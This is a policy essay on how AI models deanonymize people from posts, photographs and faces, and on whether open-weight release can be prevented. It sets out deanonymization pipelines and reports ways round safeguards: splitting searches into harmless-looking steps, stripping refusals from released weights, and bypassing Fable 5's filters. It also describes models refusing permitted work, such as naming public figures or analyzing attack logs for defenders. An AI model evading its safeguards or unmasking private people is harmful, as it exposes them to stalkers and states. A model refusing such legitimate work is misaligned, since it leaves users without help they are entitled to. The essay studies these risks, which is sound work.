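Some anonymous accounts were never hard to identify. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) points out that when a person uses the same unusual username on several sites, anyone with a search engine can link the accounts.

Narayanan's work on film ratings is a better test of what AI adds. Netflix had published its customers' ratings without their names, and Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of them to reviews posted elsewhere. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares Narayanan and Shmatikov's 2008 method with AI agents, which are models that can run programs and carry out multi-step tasks. Each method received a few of one customer's ratings, with errors added, and had to find that customer among 1,000.

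With eight ratings, the old method succeeded at least 98% of the time and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 99% of the time. With only two, the old method succeeded 56% to 60% of the time and the GPT-5 agent 79%. An agent running Claude 4.5 did no better than the old method. So AI added very little when the data was plentiful and orderly, but the better agent added a good deal when the data was sparse.

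The old method needs a table of films, ratings and dates, so it cannot use most of what people write online, such as three years of remarks about work and dogs. Lermen and colleagues developed a method that works on this kind of unstructured text. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the names, links and handles from a summary of each user's posts and gave the rest to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others.

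That experiment doesn't show how much the search engine contributed. Lermen and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a fixed pool of candidates. Their four-stage system extracted details from posts, searched for similar candidates, reasoned about the closest ones and applied a confidence cutoff. In the third stage, a cheap model picked the most likely match from the 100 closest candidates, and a stronger model checked that choice.

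They used this system to search about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those belonging to the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. They set the cutoff so that 99% of its answers would be right. At that standard, an adapted version of the 2008 method found 0.1% of the accounts, the first two stages with a simple cutoff found 4.4%, and the whole system found 45.1%. Most of the gain came from the third stage, which compares two people's life stories as an investigator would.

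Lermen and colleagues warn that their targets were easier to identify than most, because people who link their LinkedIn page to their forum profile are not hiding and probably reveal more in their posts than people who are. Agents did worse on two smaller groups of Reddit users, naming 25% to 52% of them with a precision of 72% to 90%.

People are also easier to identify when they write more. In another test, the system had to match a person's comments in one Reddit film forum to the same person's comments in others. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Someone who posts twice a year under a made-up name is still fairly safe from this method, unlike a nurse who has complained about her hospital for three years.

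### A list of 10,000 accounts

Suppose a government wants the names behind 10,000 accounts that have criticized it, and its AI agents do as well as those in the Hacker News test. At $1 to $4 per account, the search would cost $10,000 to $40,000. An investigator who spent three hours on each account would need 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work.

If every account belonged to somebody the agents could find, they would name 6,686 people correctly and 740 wrongly. But many critics will probably have left too few traces to be found, and any name the agents give for one of those accounts will be wrong.

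Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let π be the share of accounts whose owners are findable. Among those accounts, let R be the rate of right names and W the rate of wrong ones. Let F be the rate at which the system names somebody for an account whose owner is not findable. Then

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

In the Hacker News test, R was 0.669 and W was 0.074. If F is also 0.074 and only one owner in ten is findable, precision falls to 0.0669 / (0.0669 + 0.0074 + 0.0666), or 47%. The true value of F could be higher or lower.

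| Method and assumption | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, all owners findable | 6,686 | 740 | 90% |
| Agents, one owner in ten findable | 669 | 740 | 47% |
| Four-stage system with a strict cutoff, all owners findable | 4,510 | 46 | 99% |

In the second case, most of the people on the government's list have never criticized it, at least not from those accounts. A careful user would raise the cutoff and accept fewer names. Lermen and colleagues found that this can work even when only one in 10,000 accounts has a match. In their test on Reddit accounts, the method could still find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision. Among a million accounts, it would name about nine people correctly and one wrongly.

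A careless user might not check the model's identifications. A government that wants to frighten its critics may accept a list of names that is half wrong, and a lone harasser has no way to measure the error rate.

### Whether open models can do it

Lermen and colleagues' four-stage system used closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so its results do not show what someone could do with downloaded weights. Wen and Li (2026) tested that in *AgentDoxx*. They started with 822 people who had held public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. For each person, they had a model write a fictional interview about the person's work, using facts from their web pages. They then removed the names and told 15 combinations of model and settings to identify each person. Most of the combinations could search the web, but the Reddit sessions were blocked.

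The five best combinations named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of the five used open Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. When Wen and Li counted only answers the model marked as high confidence, the six strongest combinations were right 89% to 97% of the time, and three of those six used open models. Even without web search, three open models named 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

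This is good evidence that open models can identify people, though the test conditions were favorable. All 822 people had chosen to be public, and the closed models tested were not the strongest on sale. The web search also came from a commercial service, which someone running Kimi K3 at home would still need and which could keep a record of the queries.

The strongest closed models have a large advantage when they work from memory. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single piece of writing, with no web search or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Their strongest evidence came from 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. No model could have memorized who wrote them, because neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Only one of the paper's authors, who had helped run the conference,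 handled the reviews.

| Model | Reviewers correctly named |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 5.4% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the only open model in this part of the study. Kimi K3 might have done better, so the gap between the best open and best closed models may be smaller than the table shows.

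The method works only on people whose other writing the model has seen. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year, but Opus 5.5 identified none of 91 stories by writers it did not know. Someone who has a username may also still need to find the person's real name. Even so, Desai and colleagues show that releasing the weights of a model as capable as Fable 5.2 would add a great deal to what downloadable models can do, though releasing another model like DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would add almost nothing.

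### Locating photographs

Investigators could work out where a photograph was taken long before AI could, and a reverse image search will often find another picture of a building that appears in it. Neither method needs an open model, but both take patience, and working out the location by hand also takes skill.

Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models on four sets of pictures. One set resembled what people post on social media, and about 85% of its pictures contained text, such as a sign. OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 placed 61% of the pictures in that set within a kilometer of where they were taken. The best open model, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, placed 36% within that distance.

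Street scenes from around the world were much harder to locate. GPT-4.1 placed only 11.6% of them within 100 kilometers of the correct location, and the Qwen model placed 2%. Posting a selfie taken outside a café is therefore risky, but a picture of an ordinary road often reveals little about where it was taken.

A newer test does not show the gap closing. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), released in November 2026, tested models on 4,536 photographs from Flickr. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% of them within a kilometer of where they were taken, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2%. The best open general-purpose model tested, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, placed 3.0%. But that model dates from early 2025, so the test doesn't show how far the open models of late 2026 are behind the closed ones.

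Specialized systems that anyone can download did better than the general open models. One, GeoRanker, compares a photograph with a library of about four million others with known locations. It placed 12.1% of photographs within a kilometer of where they were taken, about half as many as Gemini did.

GeoRanker had originally scored much higher than that, at 32.7%. Jiang and colleagues found that the library contained some of the test pictures themselves, and many others by the same photographers. They got the lower figure by removing every picture by those photographers. The original test was a flawed way to rank software, but it resembles a real situation. A man who has collected a woman's old photographs, and knows where she took them, has a private library of this kind. On new pictures by photographers who were already in the library, GeoRanker beat Gemini by about six percentage points.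 Here too, an open system becomes more dangerous when its user has the right data.

For most other people, a closed service is now easier to use and more accurate than an open model for finding where a photograph was taken. An open model mainly adds privacy, which helps a stalker as much as an exiled journalist.

### Matching faces

Good face-matching software has been free for years. In 2017 the programmer Davis King added a face model to dlib, a free software library. The model was right 99.38% of the time on a standard test of whether two pictures show the same person. Hoan Ton-That, who co-founded Clearview AI, had no training in face recognition and learned it from research papers he found online.

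Computing power isn't much of an obstacle either. Meta's app used 2,048 numbers to describe a face. At four bytes per number, a million faces would take up about 8 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary phone. The main difficulty is getting a million faces with the correct names attached.

Better models still matter to someone who has a large database, because the number of false matches grows with its size. If software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a thousand, a search through a class of 30 will usually produce no false matches, but a search through a million people will produce about a thousand. An improved open model would therefore help a government with a large database much more than a stalker with a few hundred pictures.

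Most private users rent access to a face-search database. PimEyes, for example, searches pictures from public websites and shows the pages where a face appears, and the user looks for a name on those pages. In 2022 the *New York Times* tried it on a dozen of its own journalists, with their consent, and the service found photographs of all of them.

Two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated in 2024 how little else a stalker needs. Their system, I-XRAY, worked in five steps:

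1. A pair of Meta's smart glasses streamed video of a stranger.
2. A program picked out the face.
3. PimEyes found web pages with pictures of that face.
4. A language model read the pages and worked out the name.
5. A people-search website supplied details such as a home address.

The students tried it on people they met in public. They did not release the code, and they published instructions for how people could remove themselves from the databases it used.

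An open model could replace the software in the second and fourth steps, but nothing on Hugging Face would replace PimEyes in the third. If PimEyes closed, or removed a particular woman's face, I-XRAY would fail for her unless its user had another collection of pictures. Limits on the search service would have stopped the students, but limits on models would not have, because every model they needed was already available.

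By the same reasoning, Meta's plans matter more than any open face model. If the company built a database from the photos its users post under their own names and turned on face recognition in its glasses, that closed product would do far more to help strangers identify one another than another set of published weights would.

### What refusals and monitoring prevent

If a closed service never refuses a request or closes an account, an open model adds little beyond privacy for its user. The evidence on refusals differs sharply between identifying people from faces and identifying them from text.

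Some closed models refuse to name people in pictures. *ToolSmith* (2026) describes GPT-5 declining to answer questions such as who is in a photograph, even when the person was a public figure. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so GPT-5 sometimes scored lower than open Qwen models, one of which has only 8 billion parameters. The refusals also had a drawback for users, since someone who wanted to know which politician was in a news picture got no answer.

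Desai and colleagues report that models rarely refuse to name the author of a text. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables of records, one of them anonymous, and asked them to find the one person who appeared in both. GPT-5 did so in 85% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 92%. When the user asked only for an ordinary analysis of the data, Claude 4.5 still linked the person's records in 77% of cases.

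Companies could prevent much of this. When Ko and colleagues added an instruction to protect privacy, GPT-5 stopped making the link and Claude 4.5 made it in only 7% of cases. But the instruction also made the agents less useful. In cases where the user named a particular person to look for, it lowered Claude 4.5's score for completing the legitimate part of the work from 0.99 to 0.45.

Wen and Li tried a similar instruction on 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. Average success fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. Success for Kimi K3, an open model, fell from 97.2% to 7.0%, so open models can follow such an instruction very well. But the person who runs an open model writes its instructions, and a stalker will leave that one out. Even when models withheld the name, they described the person in detail in 58% of cases, sometimes including an employer and a field of research.

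*GEO-Detective* found that models would not guess where a photograph was taken if it carried a visible notice forbidding this. The notice does not protect people if a user has trained the model to ignore it.

A patient user can also get around refusals on a closed service. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can block their method, because each stage looks like ordinary work, such as summarizing a profile, as a recruiter might, or comparing two summaries. Another researcher, Tianshi Li, avoided refusals by splitting the search for a person into steps that each seemed harmless.

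Monitoring may work better than refusals against large operations. Someone who submits 10,000 profiles to one company leaves a long record, which the company could find if it looks for such patterns. The company is much less likely to notice a man who asks about one woman.

This kind of monitoring exposed the best-known public case of surveillance software built on an open model. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of accounts, probably run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help fix the code of a surveillance tool. The tool was supposed to collect posts about protests in Western countries and report on them to the Chinese authorities. It appeared to run at least partly on a version of Meta's open Llama model. OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from helping with the code, but neither company could switch off the tool.

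OpenAI could not confirm that anyone was using the tool as its makers described. The tool also seems to have been designed to find and summarize posts, which is different from identifying the people behind anonymous accounts. The case shows that developers of surveillance software will use an open model when one suits them, but not that anyone has been exposed as a result.

A shortage of documented cases is only weak evidence that misuse is rare. OpenAI found this case because the developers also used a closed service. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) describes researchers running two open models on their own machines, with no internet connection, to guess who had written anonymous texts. No AI company would have a record of a stalker doing the same.

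The added risk from open models that identify writers is therefore fairly small today, partly because closed services allow so much. It would grow if those services became stricter. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all began to refuse requests to unmask writers, as GPT-5 refuses to name faces, most casual users would give up, but anyone determined could switch to a model like Kimi K3, whose weights people already have on their computers.

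## Whether release can be prevented, and what trying costs

Nobody had a good way to stop Philip Zimmermann from writing PGP, or to get it back once it was on the internet. With AI models, the difficulty of preventing release depends mostly on the model's size. Only a few companies can make a leading general model, and a government can give them orders before they publish the weights. But any competent programmer can make a small face-matching model, and many have already published theirs.

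### Making, copying and running a model

Davis King built dlib's free face recognition model from published research, much as Zimmermann built PGP. He trained it on about three million pictures, some from collections that university researchers had published.

A leading general model takes far more computing. In 2025 American officials set their threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 training operations. One chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would take nearly four months. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind such models.

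Governments therefore have a point of control they never had over encryption, though it is imperfect. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, yet in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that it said rivaled the leading closed ones. Gomes also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months.

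Once the weights are public, a large model is almost as easy to copy as a small one, but much harder to run.

| | PGP | Small face-matching model | Kimi K3, a leading open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make one | One programmer | One programmer with enough labeled pictures | A few companies |
| Size | Fits on a floppy disk | About 100 megabytes | About 2.8 terabytes, at one byte per parameter |
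| What it runs on | A home computer | A phone | At least 64 AI chips, by its developer's advice |

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses Kimi K3 to show that a model can be free to download and still hard to run. A stalker who cannot afford the 64 chips it needs has to rent it from a hosting company. The company can monitor what he does, and a government can order it to stop. But this protection weakens over time. DeepSeek published six smaller models trained from R1 on the same day as R1. Gomes reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which was behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in two years. An ability that only the largest models have today may soon be available in a model that runs on a laptop.

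### What happened to MegaFace

MegaFace, a collection of photographs, shows how little a publisher can take back after release. Researchers at the University of Washington built it from pictures of nearly 700,000 people on the photo-sharing site Flickr, so that others could train and test face recognition. Companies and government agencies had downloaded it thousands of times before the university withdrew it in 2020. The downloaders included Northrop Grumman, an American defense contractor, and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells surveillance systems.

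After MegaFace's makers stopped distributing the dataset, people who had already downloaded it kept their copies and any models they had trained on it. A woman whose mother posted a childhood photo of her on Flickr has no way to find out which of those models were trained on her face, let alone remove it from them.

The university acted about five years after the first release, so a faster withdrawal might have been more effective. But a popular model can spread widely in much less time. People had posted more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's open Qwen family on Hugging Face, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. If Alibaba deleted the originals, the derived models would remain, many under other names.

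### The 2025 rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the first American export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the control as covering "certain advanced closed-weight" models. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the threshold was 10^26 operations, and American companies and those of certain allies could still send such weights to most countries without a license. *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the control excluded weights that were freely available to the public.

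Under the exemption, a company would have needed a license to send its secret weights to one customer in China, but not to post the same weights where anyone in China could download them. When officials investigated Zimmermann over PGP, they had taken the opposite view, that posting needed a license.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, that it would withdraw it. The administration said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The rule provides no evidence about whether a government can stop open release, because it was not written to do that and the requirements it did contain were never enforced.

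### The order of June 2026

The next control was much more forceful. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of organizations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to deny both versions to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to turn both off for all customers because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality.

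Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify flaws in software. The government's letter is not public, and Tech Policy Press describes its cause as contested. A single-source report suggested that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often.

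Woodward and Rogoyski call this the first use of export controls against access to a running model. It worked within hours because every copy in use was on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. If the company had published the weights on June 9, the same letter on June 12 would have closed the official download page, but anyone who had already downloaded the model could have kept running it.

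Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model. Anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 could keep using it during the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that its own model added nothing special, but this difference in access doesn't depend on what either model could do.

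The order does suggest that the government could stop an American company from publishing a large model. Before release, a large model's weights are usually on a few companies' machines, as Fable 5's were. Officials have not tried this so far. Their voluntary program for reviewing advanced models before release apparently leaves out open weights, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering adding open weights to the program.

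### Chinese open models

An American limit on release would not bind developers in China, who now make the best open models. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported on how American companies use these models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as companies that used them for customer service, coding and inventory. The companies chose the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt.

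The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build an open American alternative. They cite Huawei, whose cheap telephone equipment Congress later paid $5 billion to remove, as an example of what could go wrong. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) acknowledges that AI models would be harder to trace than equipment, because people can download a model, rename it and build it into other products.

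China's supply of AI models may depend partly on American companies. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The House committee says the developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. In the 1990s, foreign companies built encryption from published research, which Americans could not cut off.

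A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models are so good. Two people who know the Chinese developers told the same reporters that it was one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could slow the Chinese developers by policing their own customers better. Either way, distillation weakens the case for relying on closed models, because others can copy much of what a model can do by training on its answers, even if its weights stay secret.

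Estimates of how far these models trail vary with what people measure. Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited the table's first figure in testimony to Congress. Commey reports the figures from Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese models with leading American ones, average since 2023 | 7 months |
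| AI Security Institute, January to September 2025 | Open with closed models, hacking tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Open with closed models, hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| An American developer, September 2026, as the House committee reports | Zhipu's newest open model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, building attacks on software | About 5 months |

The developer that made the last estimate has a commercial reason to stress how dangerous a free competitor is. An average can also hide large differences between tasks. When British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in browser software, it never gained full control, while the best closed models did in about half the cases. But on a simulated company network, it got all the way through in one of ten tries, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. None of these tests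 measured identification, where the lag may be longer or shorter.

Foreign developers could also stop releasing open models. The House committee says that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If foreign releases stopped, a limit on American releases would stay effective for longer, but it would not affect models already downloaded.

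### The cost to American companies

Foreign customers could not buy strong American encryption in the 1990s, but in 2026 they were already using Fable 5 when they lost access overnight. Businesses that had built the model into their work had to stop partway through. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off.

Competitors took advantage of the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own hardware. A Japanese company promoted a model as free of export-control risk. They see these releases as responses to the order. The advertising may have been, but training a leading model takes longer than a day, so Z.ai must have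 started work on GLM-5.2 before the order.

They also report that Chinese open models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. The order cannot have caused most of that growth, since it had been in force for less than three weeks when they wrote. Price is a better explanation. The AI Security Institute estimated that one long hacking test would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a model from DeepSeek.

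CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks the damage to America's reputation as a reliable supplier will be hard to undo. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese models. Both forecasts are reasonable, but neither includes a figure for lost sales. Stephen Walker had stronger evidence in the 1990s, when he could name a British customer who had refused his product because of the rules.

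The order restricted a closed model, and a limit on open release would hurt different companies. Meta and Nvidia want to give models away, Meta because it benefits if developers build on them and Nvidia because it sells the chips that run them. Companies that sell access to closed models might gain, since their cheapest American competitors would disappear. Commey warns that such a company may want more restriction than is good for the public, because restriction protects its subscriptions whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company may also release too much when the harm from misuse falls on other people.

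This division matters because pressure from nearly the whole computer industry did much to end the encryption controls. Some of the industry would support a limit on open weights, so such a limit might survive longer politically even if it worked less well.

A ban on open release would make some work harder for people who defend computer systems. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, and the staff tried to use closed commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 of the attacker's recorded actions. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, and running it on their own machines also kept the records private. If a ban had made GLM-5.2 unavailable, they would have needed another model that would process the records.

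### When withholding is worth the cost

Commey offers a way to combine these considerations. A developer with a model that people could use for good or harm can keep it closed, give it to selected defenders before releasing it, or publish the weights immediately, with or without safeguards. Three groups respond. If the model is closed, defenders and "sophisticated adversaries", such as a government or a criminal organization, look for a substitute. "Opportunists" use whatever is easy to get.

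The value of a policy to society is

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b(t) is the yearly benefit at time t and H(t) is the expected yearly harm. The factor e^(−ρt) gives later years less weight, and Commey sets the discount rate ρ at 0.35. The last term, I, is a one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights.

Commey assumes that the developer keeps to its policy and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. Each group has its own constant rate, λ, of finding one, independently of the others. Its average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). That chance is also a measure of what an immediate release would add for the group by then. With Commey's illustrative rates, the results after one year are:

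| Group | Average wait | Still without a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunists, if they cannot find one at all | No limit | 100% |

Based on these numbers, release helps defenders more than it helps the adversaries officials worry about most, but it helps opportunists by far the most.

To find when delay is worth its cost, Commey uses a simpler version in which harm grows in proportion to capability. Let s be the share of the sophisticated adversaries' harm that the other effects of release would offset. Those effects are the benefits and the help to defenders, minus the harm from opportunists and the cost of being unable to recall the weights. Commey's condition then reduces to a rule. Keeping the model closed is better if the adversaries' average wait is longer than

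s / (ρ(1 − s)) years

If the other effects offset a fifth of the harm, keeping the model closed is better only if adversaries would take more than about 8.6 months to find a substitute. If the other effects offset half the harm, that threshold rises to nearly three years. However long adversaries would take, keeping the model closed is better if none of the harm is offset, and release is better if all of it is.

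For identification, a government hunting its critics is a sophisticated adversary and a stalker is an opportunist. Defenders can do little against face matching, and the harm from stalkers counts against release, so s is probably lower than it would be for a model that finds software flaws, which favors withholding. Commey's fuller version covers 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent control was the best policy in 2.5 percent of cases where opportunists did little harm and in 38.2 percent where they did the most. Overall, release with safeguards was most often the best policy, at 43.6 percent. These figures are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges for illustration, and wider ranges raised permanent control's share from 18.3 to 32.3 percent.

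The most questionable assumption is that the groups find substitutes independently, with opportunists shut out for as long as the developer's control holds. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, governments, defenders and stalkers could all download it on the same day. If a Chinese company matches a withheld American model after five months and publishes the weights, the American company has delayed stalkers, like everyone else, by only five months, and for face matching the delay is already close to zero.

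### What a few months can do

The encryption controls gave the government perhaps five years. A limit on American open models might now provide four to ten months before a foreign model caught up, so the limit's value depends heavily on how people use that time.

With software flaws, they can fix the software. Commey gives the chance that a defender who gets the model early finishes this work before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the defender's rate of finishing and τ is the length of the head start in years, the chance is

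μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With a six-month head start, a defender who needs about five months on average has a 60 percent chance of success against an adversary who needs about a year. If the defender needs two years and the adversary three months, even a one-year head start gives the defender only an 11 percent chance.

People cannot change their faces, so a head start gives them little protection against face matching. It could do more to protect anonymous accounts and photographs. A forum could use six months to stop strangers from copying its old posts in bulk, and a dissident could delete an account or take down the pictures of her street, though copies that others had already made would remain. For people to prepare, the developer would have to announce what the model can do, which might encourage other companies to build the same thing.

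Delaying a release can help even if nobody uses the time to prepare. A woman who has just left a violent partner is often in the most danger in the first months, so if he gets the tool six months later, the greatest danger may have passed. The same delay could hurt an exiled journalist who needs a private way to check her photographs now.

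## Whether a compromise between release and restriction can work

Key escrow was the compromise of the 1990s, and its critics' objections are a good test of the compromises people now propose for AI models. Abelson and colleagues objected that stored keys would create a new point of failure, that escrow would help the police only if nearly everyone used it, and that all users would pay for it. Blaze recalls that other critics doubted criminals would use it.

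All the current proposals need to be widely adopted, as escrow did, because people who can't get what they want from one model can try another. The proposals differ more in how far the other three objections apply to them.

| Compromise | New point of failure | Burden on honest users | How the determined avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key escrow | Yes, the stored keys | Cost and weaker security | Encrypt with another program first |
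| Removing data or skills before release | No | Some lost knowledge | Supply the missing facts |
| Refusals in released weights | No | Mistaken refusals | Remove them |
| Vetted access to closed weights | None for outsiders | Applications and monitoring | Use a comparable open model |
| Location checks in chips | Small | Slight | Use older or smaller chips |
| Remote shut-off in chips | Yes | Risk of losing a working machine | Use older or smaller chips |

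### Removing data or skills before release

A developer can try to keep a model from learning something by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. A program searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". The strict version dropped any document containing at least two of those words, which removed about 8% of all documents. In a milder version, a small model reviewed some of those documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

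O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models trained on filtered data did as well on unrelated tests as one trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and phrases from training data, instead of whole documents, to try to produce a model that could handle biology but not medicine. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, and scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its performance fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in less related subjects.

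Medicine is largely a body of facts, though, and it is less clear that filtering can remove a skill. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the harder case of a dangerous ability closely tied to a useful one, such as attacking computers and defending them.

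Locating photographs looks like one of the harder skills to remove from a model. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested 13 models, most of which beat people without special training, and attributed this to reasoning from visual clues combined with general knowledge of the world. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, gave general models pictures from Google Street View. Many had a median error of less than 300 kilometers, although nobody had trained them for the task. To remove the skill, a developer would have to remove either knowledge of what signs, trees and houses look like in different countries or the ability to weigh one clue against another. The model would then probably be poor at describing pictures to a blind person or helping a lost tourist.

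Filtering is more likely to work against models that recognize writers from memory. Claude Fable 5.2 could tell who wrote unpublished peer reviews because it had been trained on other writing by the same people. A developer could delete usernames and bylines from private people's posts before training, and the model might lose few other abilities. The results for biology and medicine make this plausible, though they don't test it.

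Filtering a model's training data would not stop the method of Lermen and colleagues, which finds two people's posts and gives them to a model to compare. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous biology when given the relevant passage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, gives the same warning about models that can search online. An attacker seeking dangerous biology has to find the right passage first, whereas a deanonymization search supplies the facts to the model as part of its normal operation. A model that could not tell whether two descriptions fit the same person would also be little use for finding duplicate patient records.

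Someone could also restore the missing knowledge with further training. In biology, O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good training material, since one research collection cost more than $200,000 to make. Material for identifying people, such as place-labeled photographs and forum posts with usernames, is much easier to collect.

Another approach steers unwanted knowledge into particular parts of a model during training, so the developer can delete those parts afterward. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this on models with at most 254 million parameters, removing topics such as Spanish. The test was far too small to establish what would happen in a leading model. According to the paper, the method will probably share filtering's weakness when a user supplies the facts.

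This kind of compromise cannot work for a face-matching model. Matching faces is all the model does, so removing that ability would leave the developer with nothing to release.

### Refusals in released weights

A developer can leave a model able to identify people and train it to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals.

Researchers have long hoped to make safeguards that last. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt, a small language model that people could adapt to recognize someone's profession but could adapt only with great difficulty to recognize their gender. The method mostly worked at that scale. Three years later, Casper and colleagues reported that outside testers had consistently defeated the methods developed since, and that the sturdier ones tended to damage the model's general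 knowledge and fluency.

Many developers of open models have hardly tried to prevent identification. *MultiPriv* (2025) measured how often models refused to work out private information about individuals from pictures. Meta's open Llama 4 Maverick refused at most 0.34% of requests in any category, while OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused at high rates in nearly every category. Training a model to refuse in one language may not carry over to another. Microsoft's open Phi-3.5-vision refused 35.5% of questions about identity in English but 0.2% in Chinese.

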